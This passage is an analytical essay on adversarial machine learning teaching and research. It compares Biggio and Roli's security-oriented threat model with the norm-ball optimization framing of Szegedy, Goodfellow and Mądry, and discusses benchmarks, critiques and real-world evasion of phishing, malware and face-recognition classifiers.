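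Capping the weights doesn't help against an attacker who can change many features. After enough changes, malicious apps had nearly the same feature vectors as harmless ones, and Demontis and colleagues accept that no learning algorithm could tell them apart. They argue that it is hard to make so many changes without breaking the app. Pierazzi and colleagues later weakened this argument by evading the capped SVM with code copied from harmless apps.

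## How the lectures present the model, and the courses that followed

The 2018 Trieste lectures give three "golden rules": know your adversary, be proactive, and protect your classifier. The Android detector with capped weights illustrates the last rule. The rules follow the proactive design cycle, and Biggio and Roli introduce them only on slide 47 of 156, after arguing at length that designers need them.

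The table divides the slides by topic. The slides contain no exercises, so the last column is a judgement about what an attentive student could do after each part.

| Part | Slides | What a student could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new applications, first examples of attacks | 24 | Name several kinds of system that attackers can fool |
| The classical model, image spam, the three rules | 23 | Say which assumptions an attacker breaks |
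| Know your adversary | 14 | Write down an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability |
| Be proactive: spam, PDF and Android detectors | 13 | Work out an attack on a linear filter by hand and set up a gradient attack on a nonlinear one |
| Be proactive: deep networks and a robot | 18 | Set up the same attack for images and many classes |
| Protect your classifier: defences against evasion | 13 | Explain two kinds of defence, and why hiding the gradient isn't one |
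| Poisoning and its countermeasures | 14 | State poisoning as a problem in two levels |
| Privacy attacks and backdoors | 5 | Place an attack in the table of goals and data |
| Whether adversarial examples are a real threat | 19 | Question whether an attacker would need a given attack |
| History of the field, trust in machines | 13 | Put the main papers in order |

### Objections and repeated diagrams

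The lectures begin with a question to the audience about the oldest survey of machine learning they have read. Biggio's dates from 1966, and he asks them to guess which applications it covered. Besides the bubble chambers, it covered sorting bank cheques and recognising aerial photographs, all specialised tasks for professional users. Biggio and Roli contrast these with consumer products such as self-driving cars and the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. Many more people can now reach a learning system and gain something by misleading it, but the contrast is slightly overstated, since a forger in 1966 already had a reason to fool a machine that read cheques.

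The slides next show the hacked iPhone fingerprint readers, then address two objections that a listener might raise. The first is that only old, "shallow" learning algorithms may be vulnerable. The slides answer with a picture of a school bus that a deep network classifies as an ostrich after a barely visible change, and with printed spectacle frames that make a face-recognition network mistake a 41-year-old man for the actress Milla Jovovich. The second objection is that the problem may affect only images. The slides answer with a recording of the sentence "without the dataset the article is useless", altered so that a speech recogniser transcribes it as "okay google browse to evil dot com". At this stage, the lectures use deep networks only as evidence that the danger is current, and the explanation comes more than 50 slides later.

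The lectures show the same diagram of the classical model of classification three times. It appears first with the example of a machine that reads printed characters, then with a question in the heading about whether the model still works under attack, and finally, after the spam example, with the answer that it does not. A fourth version replaces the neutral data source and the random noise with adversarial ones, so a student can see which parts of the diagram have changed. Biggio and Roli present the arms race similarly. They draw a cycle between an attacker and a designer, tell the story of image spam, and then redraw the cycle with the designer in both roles.

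Under the first rule, they set out the three parts of the adversary model. One of their examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft built to talk to young people on Twitter and shut down after 16 hours because it had started to post racist comments. The slide's title is a question about whether this was a deliberate poisoning attack, and the slide doesn't answer it. Leaving the question open seems right. Users could evidently influence what Tay posted, but the adversary model also requires a goal, and the outcome alone isn't enough to tell whether users meant to corrupt the chatbot or were just seeing what it would repeat.

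### Deep networks in the middle

The lectures cover evasion under the second rule, starting with the share-tip email, then the nonlinear detectors of PDF malware, the 3 that turns into a 7, and the Android detector. Deep networks start on slide 75, after students have seen the whole method applied to classifiers simple enough to check. Biggio and Roli write that most later attacks modify the same optimization problems, with different algorithms, starting points and stopping rules.

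They do treat one question as particular to deep networks, namely why the changes to an image can be too small to see. They answer that the score is very sensitive to the input, and more so as the number of input features grows. Even here, they illustrate the effect of regularization with a linear classifier. The attacker needs a change of size 1.7 to make the classifier mistake a 9 for an 8 when regularization is strong, but only 0.47 when it is weak.

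This order is good teaching, because nobody can work out an attack on a deep network by hand. It also suits the lecturers' account of the field's history, in which deep-learning researchers arrived late. The slide with the altered 3 dates such attacks to 2013, "one year before attacks to deep neural networks". A few slides later, the first paper on attacking deep networks is dated 2013 as a preprint and 2014 as a conference paper, so the one-year lead depends on comparing conference dates. The heading of the deep-learning part read "2013" in Trieste, and Biggio had changed it to "2014" in his 2022 course.

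### Poisoning with the same email

The lectures complete the three rules with the defences against evasion, two thirds of the way through. They then cover poisoning and its countermeasures, under the same boxing motto from the film *Million Dollar Baby* that introduced the third rule. They present no countermeasures against privacy attacks. The rules therefore organize the part on evasion well and the rest only loosely.

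Biggio and Roli reuse the share tip to explain poisoning. This time it has "university" and "campus" at the bottom, and it enters the training data labelled as spam. Retraining changes the weights of these two words from −3 and −4 to +1 each. A legitimate email that contains "year", "university" and "campus" now scores 3 instead of −6, so the filter blocks it.

The example is more instructive than the slides make it, because the same email can serve for evasion. When a spammer left the text alone and added the two words, the original filter gave the email a score of −1 and let it through. If the recipients report the email and the filter retrains on it, the words now raise the score and the spammer's trick stops working, but an attacker who wants the filter to block university mail has succeeded. Only the attacker's goal separates a failed evasion campaign from a successful poisoning attack,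 which is a good reason to teach the goal before either attack.

### The question of realism comes last

Near the end, Biggio and Roli devote nineteen slides, more than they give the first rule, to the dispute over whether adversarial examples are a real security threat. They first answer "Should we be worried?" with "No", citing a paper whose experiments suggest that a self-driving car would misread an altered stop sign only from a small range of distances. Four slides headed "Yes, we should" follow, citing work on altered inputs that keep their effect when the viewpoint changes. They conclude that such objects can exist, but that large experiments under realistic conditions are still needed to test how well they work. They also discuss the doubt raised by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that real attackers need changes nobody can see.

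This question belongs under the first rule, because a designer who knows the adversary should already know whether that adversary needs an invisible change or could more easily attack another part of the system. In the lectures, students learn to calculate attacks long before they ask who would carry them out. One advantage of the delay is that by then they have the vocabulary to explain what makes an attack unrealistic.

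The lectures end with the question of when to trust people and when to trust machines. Biggio and Roli use a riddle to show that people have biases too. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked for the first answer that comes to mind, people tend to say that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. The riddle is a better comparison than Biggio and Roli claim, because somebody wrote it to provoke the wrong answer, as an attacker designs an input to fool a model.

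### From security tasks to consumer products

The 2016 tutorial taught the same method to pattern-recognition researchers, with a narrower range of applications. IAPR listed biometric recognition, spam filtering, malware detection and intrusion detection, and promised to work through applications to the first two. In all four tasks, the designer knows from the start that somebody wants to defeat the classifier, and roughly why. The abstract warned that skilled attackers would soon target pattern recognition as its use in security tasks spread.

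By 2018 the opening examples were cars and voice assistants, and the longest worked example of a deep network was the iCub robot that mistakes detergent for a cup. These examples broadened the audience but made the first rule harder to follow. Someone designing a spam filter can study spammers, but someone designing a household robot has to imagine who would benefit from the confusion, and the slides give no example. They do give the attacker a more plausible capability, which is to alter only a region the size of a sticker.

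### The demonstration, the software and the Cagliari course

Between the parts on defences and poisoning, the Trieste slides point to a web demonstration of adversarial examples on the site of Biggio and Roli's company, Pluribus One. A full course at Cagliari later added more practical work, and its materials are open to anyone. In their overview of the laboratory's research, Demontis and colleagues list the course alongside the laboratory's software and a series of Machine Learning Security Seminars on YouTube.

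By 2022, the lecture on evasion alone had well over 100 slides. Biggio kept the old order, with PDF and Android malware before the robot and deep networks, but added a programming exercise directly after the malware detectors. Students attack a classifier in a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. The practical work uses SecML, an open-source Python library for evaluating the security of learning algorithms.

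The lecture also covers much more of the research on images. It sorts about ten attack algorithms into maximum-confidence and minimum-distance attacks, and it explains how an attacker can make a physical object fool a classifier by optimizing the change over many simulated views, with different lighting, poses and distances. The lecture also adds RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that automatically tests each model with a combination of four attacks. Biggio recommends it as standardized and easy to use, but he lists as a drawback that it tests models at one fixed budget, which gives only one point on the security evaluation curve.

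Later material puts more weight on unreliable tests of defences. Demontis and colleagues give the example of defensive distillation, whose original evaluation reported 94% accuracy under attack. When testers changed the attack's loss function, accuracy fell to 0%. For its 2024–25 reading-group exercise, the University of Cagliari set eleven papers. Four concern attacks that expose or avoid unreliable tests, and two are Biggio's own early papers on evasion and poisoning. Students who have done this reading should be quicker to doubt a defence's published figures than those who saw only the 2018 slides, which cover hidden gradients in a slide or two.

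According to the University of Cagliari's *Machine Learning Security* (2024), students should learn to analyse attacks and defences for a particular application, and to build robust models in Python and test them on benchmark data. That year's lectures still begin with threat modelling. They add defences against privacy attacks, methods for explaining a model's decisions, and guest lectures on Windows malware and on certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. In 2022 certified defences were a short part of the evasion lecture. None of the lecture titles mentions language models.

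The University of Cagliari's *Machine Learning Security* (2022) was a short online course for doctoral students, taught by Ambra Demontis. In the university's *Master's Degree in Computer Engineering, Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the subject is a 50-hour course in the second year. It is one of four options, so students can graduate without taking it.

### Roli's courses

Roli taught a version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), at a deep-learning school in Bournemouth to people with some background in machine learning but none in its security. His syllabus describes a "two-player model" of attacker and classifier, with "levels of reciprocal knowledge". The word "reciprocal" suggests that he also considers what the designer knows about the attacker, which the four components of the attacker's knowledge do not cover. The reading was the *Wild Patterns* survey, the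 half-day tutorial, and the laboratory's papers from 2013 and 2014.

His 2025–26 course with Luca Oneto and Luca Demetrio keeps the two players and the levels of knowledge (University of Genoa, 2025). The syllabus now also lists backdoors, privacy attacks, formal verification, and the difference between adaptive tests, which take the defence into account, and non-adaptive ones. The larger change is a second part on trustworthy AI, which covers the European Union's AI Act, fairness, privacy and explanation. Students attack and defend classifiers with SecML. For those assessed by assignments in class, numerical and coding exercises count for half the marks. Robotics students can also take a one-credit module in which, according to the University of Genoa, they evaluate the security of iCub's object recognition. Language models don't appear in the Genoa syllabus either.

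### Use by other universities

Teaching at Genoa is weak evidence of wider influence, because Roli works there. *Adversarial and Secure Machine Learning*, a 2018 seminar at the Technical University of Munich, is slightly better evidence, although both organisers, Bojan Kolosnjaji and Huang Xiao, had written papers with Biggio. Each student read two papers, wrote a short report and gave a 30-minute talk. The seminar started with Lowd and Meek and the Berkeley taxonomy, went on to support vector machines, and reached neural networks at the fifth of fifteen topics, an order much like that of the Trieste lectures. Biggio co-wrote five of the thirty papers on the reading list, which did not include the survey.

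The clearest sign of reuse by people without such a connection is ELTE's *Intro Data Security* (2026), the outline of a master's practicum at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest. It lists the Cagliari course as one of three works on which the practicum builds. Another is a Cambridge University Press book, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, credited to "Goodfellow, Biggio et al.". The Cambridge book of that title on Roli's Genoa reading list is by Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar, so the acknowledgement isn't a careful record of what the Budapest teachers used.

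No study seems to have examined what students learned from the lectures or these courses. The universities publish only what they intend students to learn. It is unknown whether graduates write better adversary models, or test their classifiers more thoroughly, than engineers who learned about attacks from the deep-learning literature.

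## The security framing and the optimization framing compared

The researchers who started the deep-learning literature on attacks wanted to understand how neural networks work. They did not begin with an attacker, but they arrived at much the same mathematics as the Cagliari group.

### From a puzzle about networks to a way of training them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied what networks for recognising images had learned. They first looked at single units. The pictures that excite one unit most tend to have something in common, such as a rounded stroke, but so do the pictures that most excite a random combination of units. They then tested a common assumption in computer vision, that a tiny change to a picture won't change a good network's answer. They looked for the smallest change r that makes the network f output a chosen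 wrong class l:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

In the Cagliari terminology, this is an error-specific minimum-distance attack. Finding the smallest such change exactly is too hard for a large network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for class l.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that, on every network tested, a small change could make the network misclassify any picture tried. The ostrich in Biggio and Roli's lectures comes from these experiments. On handwritten digits, calculated changes with an average size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right.

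Some of the changes also worked on other networks. Digits altered to fool a network with layers of 200 units fooled a smaller network 20.3% of the time, and digits altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise slightly stronger than these changes fooled neither network.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a linear classifier is vulnerable if its input has enough features, whereas some researchers had attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If an attacker changes each of n features by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. If m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score changes by 0.78 for an image with 784 pixels and by 150 for a photograph made up of 150,000 numbers, although no single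 pixel changes noticeably in either.

Applied to a network's loss L, the same idea gives the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL(w, x, y)).

This takes only one gradient calculation, which made it practical for researchers to produce attack images throughout training. With ε = 0.25, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on equal parts ordinary and altered digits, the error fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more.

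They justify limiting the change to ε without referring to an attacker. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier shouldn't react to smaller changes. An ε of 0.25 is far larger, but they argue that a digit's pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digit.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote attack and training as a single problem:

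minimize over w: E[ max L(w, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ].

E is the average over examples x with correct class y, and S is the set of allowed changes. In their experiments, S is a norm ball containing every change that moves no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is training. Suppose one network has an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary images and 3 on the worst allowed versions of them, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. The second network is better by this formula because its worst-case loss is lower, although the first would be better by the objective of ordinary training.

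Xu and colleagues had already applied this kind of robust optimization to support vector machines, where the inner maximum has a simple formula. Deep networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent. They used it to alter each batch of training images, then updated the weights on the altered images. To check the approximation, they started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Under their strongest attacks, the best network for digits classified more than 89% of images correctly, and a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified 46% correctly.

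"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" presents low worst-case loss over S, the set of allowed perturbations, as "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary". That claim is too broad, because a low worst-case loss rules out only attacks within S. The paper's experiments also give evidence, but not proof, that gradient descent finds the worst perturbation in S.

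### Whether the field began in 2004 or 2014

Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about adversarial machine learning is that the field began in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their findings at a conference. Besides the spam papers of 2004 and 2005, they point to a 2007 workshop at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) and to a series of workshops on artificial intelligence and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017. These papers and workshops show that researchers were studying attacks on learning systems well before 2014.

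It is less clear how much of the deep-learning work was rediscovery. The Cagliari group's 2013 attack already used projected gradients and surrogate classifiers, and Biggio and Roli are right that later work on deep networks repeated both.

The small size of the changes was new, however. The Cagliari group wanted to get malware past detectors, where it hardly matters whether a person can see the change, and some of its altered 3s looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues also expected large changes, for instance to the background of a picture, and were surprised that the changes were barely visible. Szegedy and colleagues also showed that attacks transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data, whereas the Cagliari group had trained its surrogates with the same kind of algorithm as the target and on data from the same collection.

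Biggio and Roli report that Ian Goodfellow, who worked on both early deep-learning papers, explained in a talk that the two groups had started from different premises. They describe him as acknowledging a parallel discovery, not as conceding that his own group came second. The Cagliari paper and the preprint by Szegedy and colleagues both appeared in 2013, so neither group had much chance to build on the other's work.

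The Cagliari attack was slow to receive credit. Goodfellow and colleagues discuss Szegedy's experiments in their related-work section, but not the Cagliari attack. In 2018, Mądry and Kolter's NeurIPS tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, listed the two 2013 papers one above the other, with earlier work below them, including papers by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek.

The year 2004 seems a fair starting date for research on attacks against learning systems, though it is partly a convention, since fake fingerprints are older. Szegedy and colleagues discovered that accurate image classifiers fail after changes nobody can see. That discovery explains why more people took up the subject afterwards than had after the spam papers.

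### What each framing settles before the calculation

If the attacker in the Cagliari model knows everything about the target system, uses the classifier's loss as the objective A, and may move an input by at most d_max, then the best evasion attack is the solution to Mądry and colleagues' inner maximization, with S as a norm ball of radius d_max. The two framings therefore differ mainly in what the designer decides before any calculation.

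In their tutorial, Mądry and Kolter ask which changes δ are allowed. They list small norms, rotations and "add the perturbation you need here", and call the question an important one "that we put aside". Biggio and Roli make the same question part of their first golden rule. A designer can choose S, the set of allowed changes in the min-max formula, with a particular attacker in mind, but a reader who learns the formula with S already filled in may never do so.

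The formula also leaves out the attacker's purpose, because it counts every error by its loss, regardless of who benefits. It assumes that the attacker knows the weights and that the training data is clean. Researchers who use the formula do consider other attacks. Mądry and colleagues also tested attackers without access to the network, and their networks were right more than 95% of the time on digits and 64% on photographs. Mądry and Kolter cover poisoning, backdoors and model stealing, and warn against training on data that isn't fully trusted. They add that poisoning meant to lower overall accuracy seems less of a problem in deep learning than in older methods, which is consistent with the failed attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues on a deep network. But researchers using the formula have to treat these attacks as separate topics, whereas a designer using the Cagliari model can cover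 them by changing one part of the attacker's description.

### A malware detector in both framings

A detector of malicious PDF files might use two features, the number of scripts s and the number of pages p, and block any file whose score, 3s − p, is above 0. A malicious file with two scripts and one page would score 5. The file won't work without both scripts, but its writer can add pages freely.

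A designer who starts with a norm ball might let each count change by at most 1. The worst change then removes one script and adds one page, which lowers the score to 1, so the detector still blocks the file. If each count may change by up to 2, the worst change removes both scripts and adds two pages. The score falls to −3, so the file gets through.

Both results are misleading. The first makes the detector look safe, although the writer can bring the score down to 0 by adding five pages. In the second, a file without scripts counts as a successful attack, although it no longer does anything malicious. If the writer could change each count by only 2, the lowest score for a working file would be 3.

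The designer using the Cagliari framework first specifies that the attacker cannot lower either count, then plots detection against the number of added pages. The detector catches this file with up to four extra pages but misses it with five, so the designer can see that the page count is the weakness.

The choice of S also affects training. If each count may move by ε in either direction, the worst drop in the score is (3 + 1)ε, so robust training favors shrinking both weights. If counts may only rise, the worst drop is ε, all from the weight on pages. Training against the norm ball therefore weakens the detector's use of scripts, the one feature that the attacker can't gain by changing. The min-max formula also gives the right answer if the designer restricts S to additions.

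### An image classifier in both framings

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who wants to harass a person by posting a compromising picture of them on a social network that uses a classifier to block such pictures.

In the optimization framing, the designer takes pictures from a test set and gives the attacker the filter's weights. The attacker can change each pixel by up to, say, 8/255 of its range (about 3%), and the designer measures how many pictures the filter still classifies correctly.

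The Cagliari designer would start with the harasser. The attack is an integrity violation, because the filter keeps working for everyone else. It is targeted, because it is aimed at one victim, and error-specific, because the harasser needs the filter to return "allowed". The harasser sees only whether an upload goes through, and the site may ban the account after a few attempts. But the harasser can crop the picture, add a border or draw on it, as long as the victim remains recognisable. Compared with the attacker in the first test, the harasser knows much less but can change the picture much more.

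A test on digits suggests how much the second difference matters. Gilmer and colleagues attacked a digit-recognition network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When the attack could change background pixels by any amount but left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack, which drew a randomly oriented line across the image, required no knowledge of the network and found an error after a median of six queries, and people could still read the digits.

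Under the security framing, a designer can describe this attacker more easily than calculate the attack, because no formula defines a recognisable person. In their experiments on the iCub robot, Biggio, Roli and their colleagues limited changes to images by Euclidean distance. For images, tests under the security framing can therefore look much like tests under the optimization framing.

### The case for norm balls

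Restricting attacks to a small norm ball saves a great deal of labelling. If a photograph shows a cat, every photograph close enough to it also shows a cat, so a program can produce and label any number of attack images without human help. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. A person may have to check each picture if attacks can include cropping or scribbling.

A fixed ball also makes results comparable. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank defended classifiers using the combination of four attacks that Biggio recommends to his students. For each model, they record the lowest accuracy that any reliable attack has produced. The table shows the best model to date on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, from the list that accompanies their software. An ordinary network on the same list classifies 94.78% of images correctly without an attack and 0% when attacked.

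| Year | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

This part of the field has the clearest record of progress. None of the 75 defended models on the list is newer than 2024, so either progress has slowed or the list is out of date.

Finding the worst change in a norm ball is NP-hard in general, so every published accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that were weaker than reported once Carlini, Wagner and Athalye attacked them properly. To avoid such overestimates, Croce and colleagues generally exclude classifiers that behave randomly, have zero gradients or run an optimization for each answer, because these often defeat the standard attacks without being much more robust.

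The table shows a gap of only about one percentage point in ordinary accuracy between the best defended network and the ordinary one, partly because defended networks have grown and the best is now much larger than the ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares defended models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and finds gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 points on CIFAR-10 for the models it could match directly. No defended model on this test did better than its ordinary counterpart.

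Another advantage is that a precise set of changes allows proofs. Goodfellow and Mądry, with Nicholas Carlini, Nicolas Papernot and others, discuss such proofs in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. By 2019 researchers could prove that, for some photograph classifiers, no change below a small limit would alter the answer. But the best defences without proofs seemed to withstand far larger changes. The proofs also applied only to the images tested, and nobody could extend them to new images.

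The same guide concedes that norm balls are a poor match for real attackers, but defends them as a minimum requirement, on the grounds that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. This argument is convincing for images, where an attacker who can redraw the background can also change each pixel slightly. It doesn't hold for some malware detectors, such as the monotonic ones described earlier, which are safe from an attacker who can only add features. They would still fail a norm-ball test, because the test also allows feature values to decrease.

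Norm balls are also useful when there is no attacker. Suppose a vision system fails once in a billion random situations. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search may find it. The Cagliari model adds little here because there is no attacker whose goal or knowledge needs describing.

### The search for an attacker who needs an invisible change

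Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences, all of which assume that the attacker receives a random example and may change it only within a small norm ball. They then sorted attackers by what each may submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A version that nobody can distinguish from the original | None that they found compelling |
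| Any version that preserves the original's content | An illegal broadcast of a boxing match that viewers can still enjoy |
| Anything that seems genuine | A television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Anything with the required content | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone |

In several of these cases, a subtler change would help the attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make an invisible change will use a visible one. Even the stop sign, a common example in this literature, doesn't fit the rules, because someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it.

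The norm of a perturbation is also a poor measure of whether people will notice it. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to see but changes many pixel values considerably, so the shifted photograph lies far outside the usual norm ball around the original.

Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier work on spam, malware and intrusion detection from their criticism, and they cite Biggio and Roli's survey for the history. Yet one of their objections applies to the Cagliari experiments. They find it implausible that malware writers would restrict themselves to a random existing file and a few changed features. In the Cagliari experiment on PDF files, the attacker could add at most 50 keywords to each file. The security evaluation curve reduces this problem because it doesn't depend on a single limit, but its horizontal axis is still the number of added keywords, which may have little to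 do with the malware writer's effort.

They also propose the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes for an ordinary mistake. In the RobustBench list, the best defended model misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered photographs and the ordinary network 5.22%, so this attacker succeeds slightly more often against the defended model. An attacker who can alter the photographs and choose which to use succeeds far more often. The defended model withstands attacks within the norm ball on 73.71% of photographs, so the chance that at least one of ten random photographs can be altered to fool it is about 95%, since 0.7371¹⁰ is about 0.05. In Biggio and Roli's terms, the 73.71% figure describes the risk from an attacker who must use one particular photograph, and greatly understates the risk from one who can use any.

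Goodfellow co-authored this critique but disagreed with part of it in a separate passage. He argues that a designer should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers are likely to appear. He also thinks errors matter more if attackers can find them easily and repeat them on many models. Of the two RobustBench models, the defended one makes fewer mistakes overall if more than about 1.5% of inputs come from attackers who follow the norm-ball rules. If the defence lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.8 points, the lowest matched gap in *VanillaBench*, the threshold would be about 6%. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. It supports norm-ball training for a system under constant attack, but only if the attackers follow those rules.

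According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors intended norm balls as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. So far it has done so only partly. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classifies 74.4% of photographs with heavy artificial fog, while three networks trained against norm-ball attacks correctly classify only 22.0% to 38.8%. However, such training does help on average across many kinds of image damage. Goodfellow still considers the study of small changes worthwhile as basic research, which is easier to defend than the claim that it makes deployed systems secure.

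### A common standard for testing defences

Seven months after the critique, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommended that everyone who proposes a defence state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which are the three parts of the Cagliari model. Its checklist also calls for researchers to justify any norm ball they use and, if they claim to improve security, to describe a plausible attacker. The guide recommends plotting accuracy against the size of the change to the input until every attack succeeds, which amounts to a security evaluation curve.

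Some of the vocabulary still differs. The guide uses "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and says there is no justification for studying such attackers. In Biggio and Roli's survey, a zero-knowledge attacker may be well aware of the defence and can still be a realistic threat.

The guide also covers less than the Cagliari model, since it leaves out attacks on training data and its recommendations concern attackers with full knowledge of the classifier. Its main requirement is the use of adaptive attacks, which the tester designs separately for each defence. Croce and colleagues welcome such tests but note that these take a long time and, by definition, can't be standardized. Their ranking therefore relies mainly on a fixed set of attacks and a fixed limit. Researchers can use it to compare many image classifiers at once, but someone who builds a malware detector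 still has to work out what the attacker can change.

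## Whether the model describes real attackers and present systems

Someone building a malware detector may get little help from the research literature in working out what an attacker can change. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that researchers study powerful algorithms, while attackers use simple tactics. The group works at universities and at companies such as Meta and Norton, and includes Fabio Pierazzi, who had already studied attacks that produce working programs. The idea for the paper came after a July 2022 seminar, which they recall opened with a talk about a survey of practitioners.

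### Phishing pages and false faces

One of their three case studies concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. Several models examine an image of each page, and human analysts check the pages that the detector marks as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain pages, about 2%. According to the summary by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the images and had not used optimization to produce any of the examples.

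This finding mainly challenges the attack strategy in the Cagliari model. The 2014 framework assumes that attackers pursue their goal as well as their knowledge and capability allow, and someone who blurs a logo and hopes it works falls short of this. But the model doesn't require real attackers to calculate anything, because the designer uses the gradient only to find out how bad an attack could be.

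The finding also bears on the attacker's capability, because blurring or cropping changes many pixels by large amounts. A designer who has tested a detector only within small norm balls hasn't tested it against these attackers. The Cagliari feasible set can include both changes, but only if the designer thinks of them.

The sample included only pages about which the detector was unsure, 4,600 in all. If a phisher had carried out a successful maximum-confidence attack, the detector would have confidently accepted the page and no analyst would have seen it. The case therefore shows that phishers use simple tricks, but it is poor evidence that nobody uses better ones. However, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* draws on more than this one case, and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports finding no real attacker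 who computes gradients.

Attacks on face recognition look similar. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, mostly to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. That figure counts all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed pictures and videos of somebody else. According to US prosecutors, one man later got fake driving licences past the service while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

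These fraudsters are easy to describe in the Cagliari model. They want an integrity violation, they know little more than that a camera compares faces, and they can change anything a person can wear or hold up. This description doesn't involve gradients, and it resembles the one Biggio and Roli give of people who make fake fingerprints.

Researchers have also shown that more elaborate attacks work on commercial products. Vassilev and colleagues describe a team that evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training a stand-in model and using what they learned from it against the real system. This is essentially the Cagliari group's surrogate procedure. Vassilev and colleagues add that this and similar demonstrations did not lead to attacks by criminals.

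### Whether the gradient matters

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers can't see the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector and that nobody designs such detectors to answer outsiders' queries. It concludes that the most practical attacks are blind changes that require no knowledge of the model, and that defences against gradient attacks use a lot of resources for little benefit.

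The argument about access applies mainly to the worst case of perfect knowledge, and the experiments with surrogate models showed that hiding a detector's weights isn't enough to protect it. But those experiments gave the attacker either realistic data or answers from the target, and an outsider attacking a company's intrusion detector may have neither.

The argument about cost is harder to answer, because money spent on an attacker who never comes can't be spent on the ones who do. Still, attackers may use simple methods only because simple methods work. Spammers turned to pictures when filters got good at reading text, and a detector that stops changes made without knowledge of how it works gives attackers a reason to learn better methods. A designer would need to know how much harder the next attack is, which can't be learned by counting past attacks.

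*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who uses fuzzing, which means trying many random variations and keeping those that help. It assumes that this attack works much like the paper's gradient-based attack, except that the candidate changes are random. The gradient-based attack uses the gradient to find the positions in a file that matter, and testing more candidates at each step brought only limited improvement.

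If the assumption is right, gradients affect how hard an attack is to find more than whether one exists, because a file variant that evades the detector does so however the attacker found it. That difficulty can still be decisive for an attacker who gets only a few tries. The Cagliari model has no separate component for the attacker's effort or the resources each attempt uses. Dalvi and colleagues penalized their spammer for every changed word, but not for the time needed to find out which words to change.

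### What outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what access outsiders have to their systems. They recruited participants between April and July 2023 through social media, online communities and personal contacts. About half had models in production. Almost a third (32.8%) let outsiders submit inputs and see the results, while 25.1% gave outsiders no access to training data, inputs, model or outputs.

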